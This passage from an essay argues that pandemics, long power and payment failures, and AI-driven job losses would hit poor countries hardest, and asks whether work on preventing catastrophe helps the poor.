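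The gap would then widen because hospitals in poor countries have less oxygen and fewer intensive-care beds. Unequal access to vaccines would widen it further. By January 2022, a year after most rich countries began vaccinating against Covid-19, about a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in high-income ones.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 gives an idea of how large the difference could be. Christopher Murray and colleagues (2006) used death records from that period to estimate that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed 62 million people, 96 percent of them in the developing world. About five-sixths of humanity lived there, so someone in a poor country would have been about five times as likely to die as someone in a rich one. Poor countries have young populations, which helped them against Covid, but the 1918 virus killed many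 young adults.

If a virus were so deadly that neither hospitals nor staying at home helped much, rich people would die at nearly the same rate as everyone else. Ulrich Beck argued that money buys less protection as a hazard grows, and this would be an extreme example.

### A failure of power and payments

A cyberattack that shut down electricity and payment systems would hit rich countries harder at first. Georgieva warns that a major attack on payments, trading or access to deposits could cause immediate losses and damage confidence in the financial system. Someone in Stockholm who never carries cash would struggle to buy food that day, while a farmer in Mali who sells millet for cash and has no electricity might not notice for weeks. If engineers restored both systems within a few days, people in rich countries would probably have suffered most of the harm.

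The longer the failure lasted, the more it would help to be rich. Hurricane Maria, which destroyed Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, is a rough guide. Restoring electricity to the whole island took about eleven months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated that 2,975 more people than usual died in the first six months, and death rates stayed high longest in the poorest municipalities. Households with generators could make their own electricity, and those with relatives in Florida had somewhere to go.

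A worldwide failure would also interrupt trade in fuel, fertiliser and grain. Food takes up about 7 percent of household spending in the United States and nearly 60 percent in Nigeria. If food prices doubled, the average American household could eat as before by cutting its other spending slightly, while the average Nigerian household couldn't buy the same food even if it bought nothing else. No cyberattack has caused a failure on this scale, so what would happen is largely guesswork, but it's hard to see how a long failure could leave the poor better off than the rich.

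### Wages that nobody can tax

AI could also make human labour nearly worthless without directly killing anyone. This would count as an AI catastrophe only if very many people died of the resulting poverty or if people permanently lost the power to change their situation. Georgieva writes that AI could reduce labour income and "erode the tax base". According to allAfrica, she said in Bangkok in October that this could leave governments with less money to support workers just when they need it.

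This would be hardest on countries where the AI companies aren't based. Suppose 500,000 call-centre workers in a poor country each earn $5,000 a year, or $2.5 billion in total, and their government collects a fifth of that in taxes. Their American clients then replace them with AI, paying an American company $500 million a year for it. The clients save $2 billion a year, while the workers lose their incomes and their government loses $500 million a year in tax revenue.

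If the workers had been American, their government could have taxed the clients' savings and the AI company's profits and used the money to support them, though it might not have done so. The poorer country's government usually can't, because under most tax treaties a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has some physical presence there. Some governments have tried to get round this by taxing digital sales. Canada, a rich country, dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A poorer country that sells much of what it makes to the United States would find it even harder to resist such pressure.

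### Would preventing a catastrophe help the poor?

If most of the victims would be poor, preventing these disasters would mostly benefit the poor. If Murray's estimate is right, a measure that made a pandemic like the one in 1918 one percentage point less likely would save 620,000 lives on average, about 595,000 of them in the developing world. Someone who cared only about people in poor countries would therefore have nearly as much reason to support the measure as someone who cared about everyone equally.

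This answers the complaint that only the comfortable have anything to gain from work on catastrophe, but it doesn't show that such work is the best way to help poor people. That depends on how likely the disaster is, how much the work would reduce the risk, and what else the money could buy. Estimates of all three are still needed to answer Torres's objection that marginalised people lose out when money goes to preventing disasters that may never come.

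A critic can also accept all the evidence on disasters and argue that poor people die in larger numbers because they lack clinics, savings and governments that work, so money should go there. This spending would protect poor people against an engineered virus as well as floods, ordinary diseases and unemployment, and it would help even if AI turned out to be harmless. The argument is strong when better care would help people survive a disaster. It is much weaker for a virus that nobody can treat, and it fails for extinction, which better care could not make less severe.

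Rich countries would also decide which risks to work on, since they have most of the money and nearly all of the leading AI companies. Poorer countries have good reason to worry about this, because during Covid several rich governments ordered enough vaccine to cover their populations several times over while other countries waited. A US government might take engineered viruses very seriously and show little interest in what happens to call-centre workers in Manila.

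If a company stops its AI from helping someone make a virus, it protects people in Lagos as well as people in London, even if nobody in Lagos had any say. But stockpiles of vaccines and masks protect only the people who get them. Wealthy countries trying to prevent a catastrophe for their own sake can therefore do a good deal for the poor too, but they are likely to neglect the poor when preparing to survive one.

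Rules meant to prevent a catastrophe can also harm some people more than others. If governments banned freely downloadable models because terrorists might misuse them, a clinic that can't afford a subscription would lose more than a hospital in Boston. People outside high-income countries, who make up more than four-fifths of the world's population, would need a say in such rules to get those losses considered. They have won some influence over preparations for pandemics. Under the agreement that WHO members adopted in May 2025, participating manufacturers would give the organisation rapid access to 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement left the details to a later annex.
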